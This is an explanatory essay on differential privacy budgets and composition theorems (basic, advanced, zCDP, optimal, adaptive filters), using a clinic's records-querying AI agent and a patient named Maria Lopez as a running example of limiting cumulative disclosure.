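# Privacy budgets and composition theorems as a model for limiting what an AI agent discloses over time

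## Why repeated answers give private records away, and what a privacy budget caps

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing information computed from personal records while limiting what anyone can learn about a single record. A procedure that meets the standard adds random noise to each answer, and the number epsilon (ε) bounds how much that answer can reveal about one person. These amounts accumulate across answers, so a data holder can set a maximum total in advance, called the privacy budget, and stop answering before the total exceeds it.

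Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition of differential privacy in 2006. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since used it. NIST, the US standards agency, considers the technology relatively mature but lacking common standards. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organisations judge vendors' claims.

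The method was developed for analysts querying databases. An AI agent with access to records poses a related problem in a much less controlled setting. For example, a clinic with 10,000 patients might use a language model as an agent that can query the patient records, use tools such as a web search or a laboratory's ordering system, and write to insurers, researchers, relatives and suppliers. A release is anything computed from the private records that an outside party can observe, including an emailed answer, the words the agent types into a search tool, an action it takes, or a refusal. The party that observes the release is the recipient, which may be a person, a company's service or another agent.

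### Two exact counts

Suppose an outside researcher asks the clinic's agent how many patients have a certain diagnosis, and the agent answers 41. Later the researcher asks how many patients not named Maria Lopez have it, and the agent answers 40. The difference reveals that Lopez has the diagnosis, even though both answers were true statistics about thousands of people and neither mentioned her health.

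This is a differencing attack. Dwork and Roth's standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), gives the same example with the sickle cell trait and a Mr. X, and uses it to show why several plausible defences fail. A rule against questions about small groups doesn't stop the attack, since both questions cover nearly the whole clinic. Encrypting the data doesn't help either because, as Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, the leak comes from the database working correctly.

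Checking each new question against the history and refusing any that would complete an attack is more promising, but Dwork and Roth raise two difficulties. First, a refusal can itself disclose something. If a checker blocks the second count only when the answer would expose a positive diagnosis, blocking it confirms the diagnosis. Second, if people can phrase questions freely enough, there may be no algorithm that decides whether two of them form a differencing pair, and an agent that takes questions in ordinary English allows about as much freedom as any query system could.

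### Rebuilding the whole table

This kind of subtraction needs exact answers, but Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that making the answers slightly inexact is not enough to protect the records. In their model, the database holds one secret bit per person, such as 1 for patients with the diagnosis and 0 for the rest. The attacker can ask how many 1s there are in any group of patients, and each answer can be wrong by up to E.

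The attacker asks for the count in every possible group of patients, then goes through every possible list of bits and discards any list that disagrees with some answer by more than E. The true list is never discarded, so at least one list remains, and the attacker chooses any remaining list. For the group of patients whose true bit is 0, the reported count is within E of both the true count and the chosen list's count, so the chosen list is wrong about at most 2E of them. The same holds for the patients whose true bit is 1, so the chosen list is wrong about at most 4E patients in total. Even if every answer is off by as much as 5% of the number of patients, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the secret bits.

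Nobody will ask that many questions, since a group of just 41 patients has more than two trillion subsets. But Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that needs far fewer. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) restates this result in a modern form. If a database holds n people and the errors stay well below √n, a number of random questions proportional to n is enough to recover almost all the bits, and the computation is fast. For the clinic, √n is 100. Dwork notes that √n is also roughly the error that comes from drawing a sample of n people in the first place. An analyst would like the added noise to be smaller than this sampling error, but the attack can overcome noise that small.

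The attacker also does not need to name anyone. In the attack Cohen and colleagues describe, the questions select patients only by ordinary attributes, such as eye colour or month of birth. Some of those researchers used such attacks against Diffix, a family of commercial query systems designed to prevent them. The Census Bureau ran its own, larger reconstruction in 2018, and the result led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

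Answering enough questions accurately enough destroys privacy, a principle Dwork and Roth call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. They stress that it applies to every technique for protecting data. A scheme for limiting an agent's releases therefore cannot avoid it by measuring those releases differently.

### What the definition requires

Both attacks work because an answer depends on one person's record, and it is this dependence that differential privacy bounds. Call two datasets neighbouring if they are identical except that one of them contains one extra patient's record. That record is the protected unit, the thing whose presence or absence the noise has to hide. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper, define a randomised procedure M as ε-differentially private if, for every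 pair of neighbouring datasets x and y and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S].

The bound applies in both directions because x and y can be swapped. For a particular output, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and ε limits its size. No finite ε limits the loss from the agent's exact count, because the answer 41 has probability one with Lopez in the records and zero without her, which makes the ratio infinite. The same is true of any procedure that uses no randomness, unless it ignores the data altogether.

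A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side, which allows the bound to fail slightly. With δ at one in 10,000, the clinic could publish each patient's complete file with probability one in 10,000, on average one whole file per release, and still satisfy the definition. Dwork and Roth therefore want δ far below one over the number of records. People often describe δ as the probability that the ε bound fails, as Dwork and Roth do in their textbook. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* that this condition is stricter than the definition, and some (ε, δ)-private procedures do not meet it.

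What does a given ε mean for Lopez? Kazan and colleagues express it as a limit on belief. They assume the worst kind of observer, one who already knows every other record in the database and is unsure only whether the target's record is there. If that observer starts with probability p, then after seeing an ε-private release the probability can be at most

p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)),

with a matching lower limit. In terms of odds the rule is simpler: the release can multiply or divide them by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 a belief of 50% stays between about 48% and 52%. At ε = 1 the odds can grow by a factor of 2.72, which takes 50% to 73%. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and an observer who began by giving the matter one chance in a thousand could end up 96% sure. The guarantee still holds in a formal sense at that level, but it protects Lopez from very little. Choosing ε is a social question,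 in Dwork's view, and the values she has in mind run from 0.01 to about 1.1.

### Adding the noise

The amount of noise a question needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing one protected unit can change the true answer. A count of patients has sensitivity 1. For a total of patients' bills, the sensitivity is the largest possible bill, so the clinic would need to set an upper limit on bills before it could release the total.

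The Laplace mechanism computes the true answer and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric, peaks sharply at zero and has density proportional to e^(−|z|/b). A larger scale b spreads the distribution more widely. Adding or removing one patient shifts the centre of the noisy answer's distribution by at most the sensitivity, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity/b). Setting b to the sensitivity divided by ε makes this bound e^ε, as the definition requires.

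The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the database, so the method suits statistics about many people. Dwork and Roth give the example of counting how many people in a national census have each of 10,000 first names. Each person has one first name and so affects only one count, which keeps the sensitivity of the whole table at 1. With ε = 1, there is a 95% chance that all 10,000 counts are within about 12 of their true values, in a country of more than 300 million people. The same noise is negligible in a count of millions but would hide the answer to a question about one patient. It has to, because the definition rules out an accurate answer to that question.

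Nothing done with a protected answer can weaken its guarantee, so long as nobody goes back to the records. This property is called post-processing. To prove it, let f be any further computation on the output of M, and let S be any set of final results. The results in S come from some set T of outputs of M, and the inequality already holds for T, so it holds for S. The clinic's agent can therefore put a noisy count into an email, round it, translate it or build an argument on it without using any more of the privacy budget. Nor can a recipient get around the guarantee by matching the count against outside sources. That kind of matching defeats ordinary anonymisation. The researcher Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by linking "anonymised" hospital data to the voter roll.

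### One noisy count, then a hundred

In the example of the 41 patients, the clinic now has its agent answer counts only through a Laplace mechanism with scale 10. The sensitivity is 1, so each answer uses ε = 1/10 = 0.1 of the privacy budget. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times the scale, here about 14. The researcher might hear 33 for the first question and 52 for the second. The difference between two such answers has a standard deviation of 20, and Lopez contributes only 1 to it, so the attack fails.

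A single attempt fails, but if the agent draws fresh noise every time, the researcher can repeat the question and average the answers. The standard deviation of the average falls to about 1.4 after 100 answers and 0.14 after 10,000, which is small enough to reveal the exact count. Each answer stayed within the limit of 0.1, so a limit on each answer does not limit the total disclosure.

Dwork rejected the idea of having a database curator remember its first answer and repeat it, because people can ask the same question in different words and the curator cannot in general recognise that they have. An agent that repeated its first answer would have the same problem, and a recipient talking to a language model has even more ways to rephrase a question.

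The clinic can instead add up privacy losses. Under the simplest rule, the epsilons add, so 100 answers at ε = 0.1 total 10, which in the worst case lets odds shift by a factor of 22,000. Plain addition overstates the damage here, because an average with a standard deviation of 1.4 separates 41 from 40 only weakly, and the clinic could have released one equally accurate count at ε = 1. Sharper composition theorems recover part of the difference, but plain addition is still a sound safeguard. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the data holder stops at the first question whose epsilon would carry the sum past a preset ε, the entire exchange is ε-differentially private, even when the analyst chooses each question based on earlier answers. With a budget of 1, the researcher gets ten counts and then a refusal. Unlike the history checker's refusal, this one depends only on the questions' epsilons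 and not on the records, so it tells the researcher nothing about Lopez.

### What stays outside the guarantee

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the more ambitious aim that nobody with access to a database should learn anything about a person that they could not learn without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) shows that no useful database can meet this aim. In the paper's example, a person's exact height is treated as a secret, and somebody knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database that publishes average heights by nationality then reveals Gross's height to that person, whether or not Gross is in the database.

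Differential privacy keeps released results close to what they would have been without a given person's record. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) formalizes this as a guarantee about an observer's conclusions, which stay close to what they would have been had the clinic left that record out, whatever the observer already knew. The guarantee does not prevent inferences that would hold with or without the record. If the agent's noisy statistics show that nearly everyone on a certain drug has a certain illness, an employer who knows that Lopez takes the drug can infer that she probably has the illness. The clinic has still fully kept its guarantee to Lopez, though she may disagree.

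The choice of protected unit can also leave a gap. If the clinic's database has one row per visit and the noise hides one visit, the guarantee for a patient with 20 visits is 20 times weaker, because the bound for a group of k rows is kε. The noise also protects only what is released, not the stored records. The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* from NIST (Near and Darais, 2023) warned that a breach of the raw data nullifies any guarantee about the statistics.

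### From a database to an agent

Dwork places differential privacy in a setting where the data holder has already settled who may access data, where it may flow and for what purposes. A clinic with an AI agent hasn't permanently settled any of these. The agent can send a whole record to the wrong address, and much of its legitimate work, such as writing a referral letter or booking an appointment, concerns one patient at a time, where noise with a standard deviation of 14 would make an answer useless. But the clinic still faces the problem that privacy budgets were invented for, because its agent will make thousands of releases and somebody may combine them.

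Views differ on whether something like a privacy budget can cap what such an agent discloses over a session or over its whole deployment. One view is that the formal budget will work if the agent's releases pass through randomised procedures with a provable ε. Another keeps the cumulative cap but counts a unit that suits ordinary text better, such as weighted fields or bits, and gives up the guarantee of differential privacy. A third view is that the clinic should control where information goes instead of how much is disclosed, by labelling its data, tracking the labels through everything the agent computes, and blocking any flow to a recipient without clearance.

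## How privacy losses add up over many releases

A composition theorem bounds the total privacy loss from several releases, given the loss from each one. Adding the losses from the clinic's hundred noisy counts gives a bound of 10, about twice the bound the clinic can use if it accepts a δ of one in a million.

### Why the epsilons add

Suppose the agent makes two releases, one ε₁-private and the other ε₂-private. Let x be the clinic's records with Maria Lopez in them and y the same records without her. The probability of seeing output a and then output b is the probability of a, times the probability of b given a. Comparing the two datasets therefore gives

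(Pr[a | x] / Pr[a | y]) · (Pr[b | x, a] / Pr[b | y, a]) ≤ e^(ε₁) · e^(ε₂) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

Each further release multiplies the bound by another factor of e^ε, so k releases at ε each are kε-private together, a result called basic composition. This holds even if the researcher chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, because the second factor is conditioned on that answer. If each release is (ε, δ)-private, the deltas add too, and the k releases together are (kε, kδ)-private.

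Nobody can improve on this sum without allowing some δ. Steinke (2022) shows why in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, using counts like the clinic's. Suppose Lopez belongs in all hundred counts, and every noisy answer is at or above the true count that includes her. Each answer is then e^0.1 times as likely with her record as without it, so the hundred together reach a ratio of exactly e^10. Basic composition accounts for this case even though it requires all hundred noise draws to be positive, which has a probability of about one in 10^30.

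### The loss as a random variable

The privacy loss depends on the output, and the output is random, so the loss is random as well. Let P be the distribution of outputs with Lopez's record and Q the distribution without it. Draw an output Y from P, and the loss is

Z = ln(P(Y) / Q(Y)).

Z is positive when the output is evidence that Lopez is in the records, which is true, and negative when it is evidence that Lopez is not.

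The clinic adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to a true count that is 41 with Lopez and 40 without her. When she is included, the noisy answer is 41 or more half the time, which gives a privacy loss of +0.1. About 45% of the time the answer is 40 or less, and the loss is −0.1. In the remaining 5% or so, the loss is between those two values. The positive and negative losses nearly cancel, so the mean loss is about 0.0048, about a twentieth of the maximum.

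The mean loss is also below ε for any other ε-private procedure. It could equal ε only if every output were e^ε times as likely under P as under Q, but then the probabilities under P would add up to more than 1. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010) used this observation in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* to show that the mean loss is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is close to ε² when ε is small.

The proof is short. Take the mean loss and add the mean loss with P and Q swapped, which is never negative. The result is the sum over all outputs y of

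(P(y) − Q(y)) · ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

The logarithm is at most ε in absolute value. The difference P(y) − Q(y) is at most e^ε − 1 times the smaller of the two probabilities, and those smaller probabilities add up to at most 1. Multiplying the two limits gives a bound of ε(e^ε − 1). Steinke tightens this to ε²/2, which is 0.005 at ε = 0.1, barely above the Laplace figure.

When the releases use independent noise, their privacy losses add like independent random variables. The total loss for a hundred counts has a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1, so a total of 10 is almost ten standard deviations above the mean.

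Counting only the mean loss against the clinic's privacy budget is not enough, because the mean can be small even when a very large loss is possible. A procedure whose loss is 20 one time in a thousand, and about zero otherwise, has a mean loss of only about 0.02, yet it occasionally exposes Lopez completely. Steinke objects to average-based measures in general because, to rule out the bad procedures, a data holder would have to set the limit so low that it also ruled out the good ones. A useful bound must limit how large the loss can get, except with a small, stated probability.

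### The square-root bound

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved such a bound, now known as advanced composition. For any δ' above zero, k releases that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (ε', kδ + δ')-private, where

ε' = ε√(2k ln(1/δ')) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term allows for the total loss exceeding its mean by chance. It grows with the square root of k because independent fluctuations partly cancel. The second term is k times the bound on the mean loss.

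The theorem covers releases from different databases as well as repeated questions to one. In each round, an observer picks two neighbouring databases, one with a person's data and one with junk in its place, and a private procedure to run. The observer sees the output and uses it to plan the next round. Because the databases may differ from round to round, the model covers everything that organisations release about somebody over a lifetime, even if those organisations don't know about each other.

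When an observer adapts in this way, the losses depend on one another, so the usual results for independent sums no longer apply. But whatever has happened so far, the next loss is at most ε in size and its mean is at most ε(e^ε − 1). These two facts are enough to apply Azuma's inequality, a standard result about sums of this kind, which implies that the total exceeds k times the mean bound by more than zε√k with probability at most e^(−z²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ' gives z = √(2 ln(1/δ')), and the formula follows.

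The last step is to get from the bound on the loss back to the definition of privacy. The output sequences whose loss exceeds ε' have total probability at most δ', and every other sequence is at most e^(ε') times as likely with Lopez as without her. So for any set S of possible output sequences, the probability of S with Lopez is at most e^(ε') times its probability without her, plus δ'. If the individual releases have their own δ, each can depart from the pure guarantee with a small probability, and over k releases these probabilities add up to kδ.

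When the individual releases have δ = 0, the failure that δ' allows is fairly mild. Basic composition still holds, so even in the one-in-a-million case the loss from a hundred counts can't exceed 10. A procedure that publishes somebody's whole file with probability δ fails much more severely.

### When the refinement helps

With δ' at 10⁻⁶, advanced composition bounds the total privacy loss from the clinic's hundred counts at about 6.3, of which 1.05 covers the mean loss and 5.26 allows for chance variation above it. This lowers the limit on how far an observer's odds can shift from a factor of 22,000 to about 550, which is a big improvement but still far from strong protection.

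For ten such counts, the formula gives a bound of about 1.8, while plain addition gives 1. The clinic can use whichever bound is smaller, and at this ε and δ' advanced composition gives the smaller one from the 35th release onward. At ε = 1, a hundred releases give a bound of 100 by addition and about 224 by the formula. The formula never gives a smaller bound once ε reaches ln 2 (about 0.69), because e^ε − 1 is then at least 1 and the mean term alone is at least as large as the plain sum.

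Advanced composition helps most when there are many tiny losses. Suppose the clinic wants to answer 10,000 counts within a total ε of 1. Under basic composition, each count can use only 0.0001, so the noise has a scale of 10,000, as large as the number of patients. Under advanced composition, with δ' again at 10⁻⁶, each count can use about 0.0018, and the scale falls to about 544. With that much noise, a count can still show whether a treatment is common or rare among the clinic's patients.

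No theorem can remove the square root as well, because Dinur and Nissim's attack can reconstruct the data when the noise is well below the square root of the number of patients, using about as many questions as there are patients. The noise therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of questions, and advanced composition is already within a modest factor of that limit.

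### Questions about different patients

Privacy losses do not add up when each person's record affects only one of the releases. If the agent publishes a noisy count for each age band, Lopez falls into only one band. Adding or removing her record changes the input to that one count, and the probabilities for all the other counts cancel in the ratio. The privacy loss for the whole table is therefore the largest ε of any cell, which is 0.1 if every cell has ε = 0.1. This is called parallel composition, and it also applies to the census table of first names.

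The result depends on how the clinic divides its records. Course slides from OpenDP, an open-source privacy software project, state the theorem for disjoint subsets of the row space, the set of all possible records. A fixed rule must therefore assign each record to a part based on that record alone. Age bands meet this requirement, but splitting the patients into the first 5,000 in alphabetical order and the rest does not, because adding Lopez to the first group pushes another patient into the second and so changes both groups.

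The privacy loss also depends on what counts as a neighbouring dataset. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan compare databases of equal size that differ in one row. Under that definition, Lopez's row can move from one age band to another, which changes two counts and can double the loss. Losses also add up for a patient who appears in several parts of the data. If the clinic counts patients by ward and Lopez stayed in three wards, her total loss from those counts is 0.3.

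Real questions usually overlap somewhat. If the agent publishes counts by age band and then counts by postcode, every patient falls into one cell of each table, and the total privacy loss is 0.2 however many cells there are. *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* (2021) shows that making the best use of the theorem means finding the largest set of questions that all cover some common point, which the paper calls the maximum overlap. This is easy for two tables like these but can be very hard for a large set of free-form questions. Earlier work had shown that one version of the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, although graph algorithms can approximate the answer. Parallel composition does not help an agent whose recipients all ask about the same patient.

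### Better units for the account

An (ε, δ) pair is an awkward unit for tracking privacy loss. Both numbers grow as releases accumulate (Cook, 2020), and the pair keeps only one fact about how the loss is distributed. It works better to keep a fuller description of the loss, add that up across releases, and convert to ε and δ once at the end.

Rényi differential privacy does this with exponential averages of the loss. For a chosen order α greater than 1, the cost of a release is

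ln(E[e^((α−1)Z)]) / (α − 1),

where E is the average over the random output. A high order gives more weight to rare large losses, and as α goes to infinity the cost becomes the ordinary ε. For independent releases the average of a product is the product of the averages, so after taking logarithms the costs at any one order simply add. The order itself stays fixed.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, covers all the orders with a single number ρ. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if

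E[e^(tZ)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ) for every t ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is the exact value for a normally distributed loss with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so the condition keeps the upper tail of the loss roughly no heavier than that of a normal distribution. The values of ρ add over releases, even when later questions depend on earlier answers. Steinke proves that every ε-private procedure satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2.

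The share of the privacy budget a release uses grows with the square of its ε, so doubling ε quadruples it. The clinic's hundred counts use 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. The equally accurate single count at ε = 1 also uses 0.5, whereas under plain addition it used only a tenth as much as the hundred counts. The two cases still differ, because the privacy loss from the single count can never exceed 1, while the hundred counts have a small chance of a loss several times larger.

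To convert ρ back, apply Markov's inequality to e^(tZ). The probability that the loss exceeds ε is at most e^(t(t+1)ρ − tε), and choosing the best t turns this into e^(−(ε−ρ)²/4ρ). Solving for ε gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the total is about 5.8, compared with 6.3 from advanced composition. Both totals include the same allowance of 5.26 for losses above the mean. They differ only in the bound on the mean, which is 0.5 here and 1.05 in advanced composition. Steinke also gives a tighter conversion, which lowers the total to about 5.2.

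### Gaussian noise and the attacker's test

Gaussian (normally distributed) noise best suits this way of adding up losses. If a count has sensitivity 1 and the noise has variance σ², the privacy loss is also normal, with mean ρ = 1/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ. Because this loss has no upper limit, Gaussian noise does not satisfy pure ε-differential privacy for any finite ε. But sums of independent normal variables are normal, so when each release uses independent noise, the total loss is exactly normal, and its mean and variance are the sums of those for each release.

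The clinic's Laplace noise has variance 200. Gaussian noise with the same variance gives ρ = 0.0025 per count and 0.25 for a hundred counts. Steinke's exact formula converts this to a total ε of about 3.3 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The answers are just as accurate as before, and the limit on the shift in odds is now a factor of about 27.

There is another way to read these numbers. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, treat the observer as somebody running a statistical test to decide whether a person is in the database. The test can raise a false alarm or miss the person, and a procedure is (ε, δ)-private exactly when

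false alarm rate + e^ε × miss rate ≥ 1 − δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two rates swapped. Differential privacy therefore means that no test can make both errors small.

Gaussian differential privacy measures privacy loss in terms of this test. A procedure has level μ if detecting a person is at least as hard as distinguishing a standard normal variable from one whose mean is μ higher. For a count with Gaussian noise, μ is 1/σ. Over several releases, the total μ is the square root of the sum of the squared levels. The clinic's hundred counts have μ = 0.07 each and 0.71 together. An attacker who accepts a 5% false alarm rate will detect Lopez at most 17% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing at random.

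That figure is much more reassuring than ε = 3.3 suggests. Given only the pair (3.3, 10⁻⁶), the clinic could promise only that the same attacker detects her at most about 96% of the time. Both figures describe the same hundred answers, but the 96% bound must hold for every procedure that satisfies the pair, and most of these would leak far more than Gaussian noise does at an ordinary false alarm rate.

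One can keep the entire distribution of the privacy loss instead of a summary. Steinke shows that the distribution for several independent releases is the convolution of the separate ones, which is the standard operation for adding independent random variables. *Privacy Loss Classes* (2019) uses this approach, on the grounds that earlier methods based on exponential averages gave only loose bounds when converted back to ε and δ. Its analysis also covers outputs whose loss is infinite. A full distribution is less convenient to track than a single ρ, but a computer can handle it.

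### The exact optimum

Kairouz and colleagues found the tightest bound on total privacy loss that any theorem can give using only the ε and δ of each release. Their result relies on a simple procedure called randomised response. If the secret is one bit, such as whether Lopez is in the records, the procedure reports the true bit with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one otherwise. At ε = 0.1, it reports the true bit 52.5% of the time. For any pair of neighbouring datasets, post-processing the reported bit can exactly reproduce the output distribution of any ε-private procedure. Post-processing never increases privacy loss, so no sequence of ε-private releases can lose more privacy than an equally long sequence of randomised responses with the same ε.

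This reduces the whole problem to counting coin flips. If l of the k reports are true, the loss is (2l − k)ε. The smallest δ that goes with a given total ε' is then

δ = Σ C(k, l) · p^l · (1 − p)^(k−l) · max(0, 1 − e^(ε' − (2l−k)ε)),

with the sum running over l from 0 to k, where C(k, l) is the number of ways of choosing l reports out of k. For a hundred releases at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the smallest ε' is about 4.8. The three running examples come out as follows. Basic composition needs no δ, and the other columns use 10⁻⁶.

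| Releases | Basic | Advanced | zCDP, simple conversion | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at ε = 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 at ε = 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 100 at ε = 1 | 100 | 224 | 103 | 84 |

Ten releases are too few for any saving, because the chance that all ten coins come up true is about one in 630, far above the one in a million that δ allows. At ε = 1, the exact method gives a total of 84, compared with 100 from addition, so the 224 is high mainly because the formula is loose. Even so, a total of 84 protects Lopez no better than 100 does.

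The Gaussian total of 3.3 can be lower than the optimum of 4.8 because the optimum covers the worst procedure with a pure ε of 0.1, and Gaussian noise isn't one of those procedures. Kairouz and colleagues wrote that there is "nothing special" about Gaussian noise under composition, since their theorems give the same sufficient variance for Gaussian and Laplace noise. The exact totals differ, though. Kairouz and colleagues also show that the whole-number version of Laplace noise reaches a total of exactly 4.8 when Lopez affects every count. Gaussian noise with almost the same variance has a total of 3.3, a useful reduction for a clinic with a fixed privacy budget.

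An agent's releases will rarely all have the same ε. When they differ, the exact calculation depends on which coins gave the true answer as well as how many did, so it requires a sum over every subset of the releases. Forty releases have more than a trillion subsets. In *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, Murtagh and Vadhan (2015) proved that the problem is #P-complete, so there is almost certainly no shortcut to the exact answer. #P-complete means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The problem stays that hard even when every δ is zero and the epsilons add up to a small constant.

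The hardness matters little in practice because Murtagh and Vadhan also give an algorithm that approximates the optimum as closely as desired in a reasonable time, adapted from a method for counting solutions to the knapsack problem. In their tests of equal releases, the exact bound was 30–40% lower than the advanced composition bound, compared with about a quarter lower in the clinic's example. They built the algorithm into a tool for research data repositories that lets users choose statistics and divide one privacy budget among them.

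### What the theorems assume

Sequential composition theorems all require each release to be private whatever the earlier outputs were, and those outputs are the only history they take into account. If the agent keeps the exact count of 41 in its working notes while sending out a noisy 52, and the exact figure later shapes a reply, that reply depends on the records in a way the privacy accounting misses. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan faced this problem with their algorithm, which carries internal weights from one round to the next. They treated each round's private output as already released, recomputed the weights from those outputs and the database, and counted every later use of the weights as a new access to the data. An agent with a memory needs to count later uses of its notes in the same way.

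Each release must also satisfy differential privacy individually. Definitions that assume a less informed observer need a separate analysis of what several releases reveal together. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (Breutigam and Reischuk, 2026) studies one such definition, statistical privacy.

The agent must draw fresh noise for each new question. Suppose it draws one Laplace number and adds it both to the count of all patients with the diagnosis and to the count that leaves out Lopez. Each answer alone is 0.1-private, but subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and leaves exactly 1, which reveals that Lopez has the diagnosis. A software fault that reuses a random seed would have this effect. Repeating the same noisy answer is harmless because it is post-processing.

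All the losses must also refer to the same protected unit. If one system has a loss of ε = 0.1 per visit and another has a loss of ε = 0.1 per patient, their sum of 0.2 is not the total loss per patient. If a patient can have up to 20 visits, the per-visit loss converts to 2 per patient, and the correct total is 2.1. The clinic must make this conversion before adding the losses, so it needs a limit on visits per patient.

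Except for the one that adds the epsilons, the theorems as stated here also assume that the number of releases and their epsilons are fixed before the first question. An agent in an open-ended conversation can't guarantee this.

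## Keeping count when each question depends on the last answer

An agent rarely knows at the start how many questions it will ask or how accurate each answer needs to be. It might find a rough count surprising and ask for a more accurate one, or get what it needs from the first answer and stop. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) use two programs to show how much of this behaviour the classical composition theorems cover. The first program asks k questions and stops. It chooses each question in light of the earlier answers, and each answer has noise for the same ε. The theorems cover this program because only the questions depend on the answers. The second program keeps asking until a noisy answer passes some threshold. As a whole it has no fixed ε, because nobody can say in advance how long it will run. If it stops after k questions, can the clinic apply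 a composition theorem as if k had been fixed from the start?

With plain addition it can, because the bound on each release holds whatever led the agent to choose its ε.

The advanced composition bound can fail if an observer chooses when to stop. If each release is a randomised response, the running privacy loss rises by ε after a true report and falls by ε after a false one. For any number of releases k fixed in advance, the loss exceeds its average by a certain multiple of √k with only a small probability δ. But an observer who can stop at will has a new chance to catch the loss above that level after every release. Over an unlimited run, a random walk is certain to exceed its average path at some point by any fixed multiple of √k, so no bound of that form can hold at every moment. The wait may be extremely long when δ is tiny. Rogers and colleagues study runs with as many rounds as there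 are records, where the problem nearly vanishes once δ is far below one over the number of records.

### Filters and a worked example

Rogers and colleagues propose two tools, the privacy filter and the privacy odometer. A privacy filter has a fixed cap on total loss. Before each release, it checks the epsilons and deltas so far, together with those of the proposed release, and returns either "continue" or "halt". The filter is valid if the whole exchange stays within the cap however the analyst behaves. A privacy odometer has no cap. It gives a running figure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at or above the true loss at every moment.

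The simplest valid filter is the running sum of epsilons described earlier. For releases with δ = 0, it works like this:

```
spent = 0
for each release the agent proposes, with loss e:
    if spent + e > cap:
        refuse, without touching the records
    else:
        spent = spent + e
        run the release on the records and return the noisy output
```

The original version stops permanently at the first refusal. Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023) note in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* that letting the analyst ask a different question after a refusal is equivalent.

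Suppose a researcher asks the clinic's agent whether the clinic has enough patients for a trial that needs about 50 people with a certain diagnosis. The clinic has 41. The protected unit is one patient and the cap is ε = 1.

| Step | What the agent proposes | ε | Decision | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rough count of patients with the diagnosis | 0.1 | Continue; answer 58 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Sharper count of the same patients | 0.4 | Continue; answer 43 | 0.5 |
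| 3 | Email to the researcher giving the figure 43 | 0 | No access to the records | 0.5 |
| 4 | Table of these patients by age band | 0.3 | Continue | 0.8 |
| 5 | Count of those taking a certain drug | 0.4 | Refuse, since the total would be 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | The same count with more noise | 0.2 | Continue | 1.0 |

The agent ran the second count because 58 was too close to 50 to settle the matter with that much noise. A plan written in advance would not have included that query. The email uses none of the budget because it is post-processing, and the age table uses 0.3 in total because each patient falls into only one band. The refusal at step 5 reveals nothing new about the records, because the agent chose its epsilons using only noisy answers already counted in the total. If it had looked at the exact count before choosing ε, that choice would itself have disclosed something about the records,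 and the total would not have included it.

After step 6, the agent can keep discussing its results indefinitely, but it can't query the records again. Together, the six steps can shift anyone's odds about Maria Lopez by a factor of at most 2.72.

### How much of the square-root saving survives

Rogers and colleagues also built a filter whose bound on total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of releases, as in advanced composition, but with worse constants. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives a filter that avoids the worse constants. When every release has δ = 0, this filter lets the agent continue as long as half the sum of the squared epsilons is at most a preset ρ. That ρ converts to an overall ε and δ by the same zCDP formula that applies to a plan fixed beforehand.

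Suppose the clinic wants a total ε of 1 with δ at one in a million, which makes ρ about 0.0175. If the agent asks for counts at ε = 0.01 each, plain addition allows 100 of them, the 2016 filter allows about 147 and the newer one allows 349. A fixed plan under zCDP would also allow 349, so letting the agent choose each question based on earlier answers doesn't reduce the number of counts. As with advanced composition, the newer filter allows more counts than plain addition only when the individual losses are small, here below about 0.035. In the trial example, this filter would have blocked the second step.

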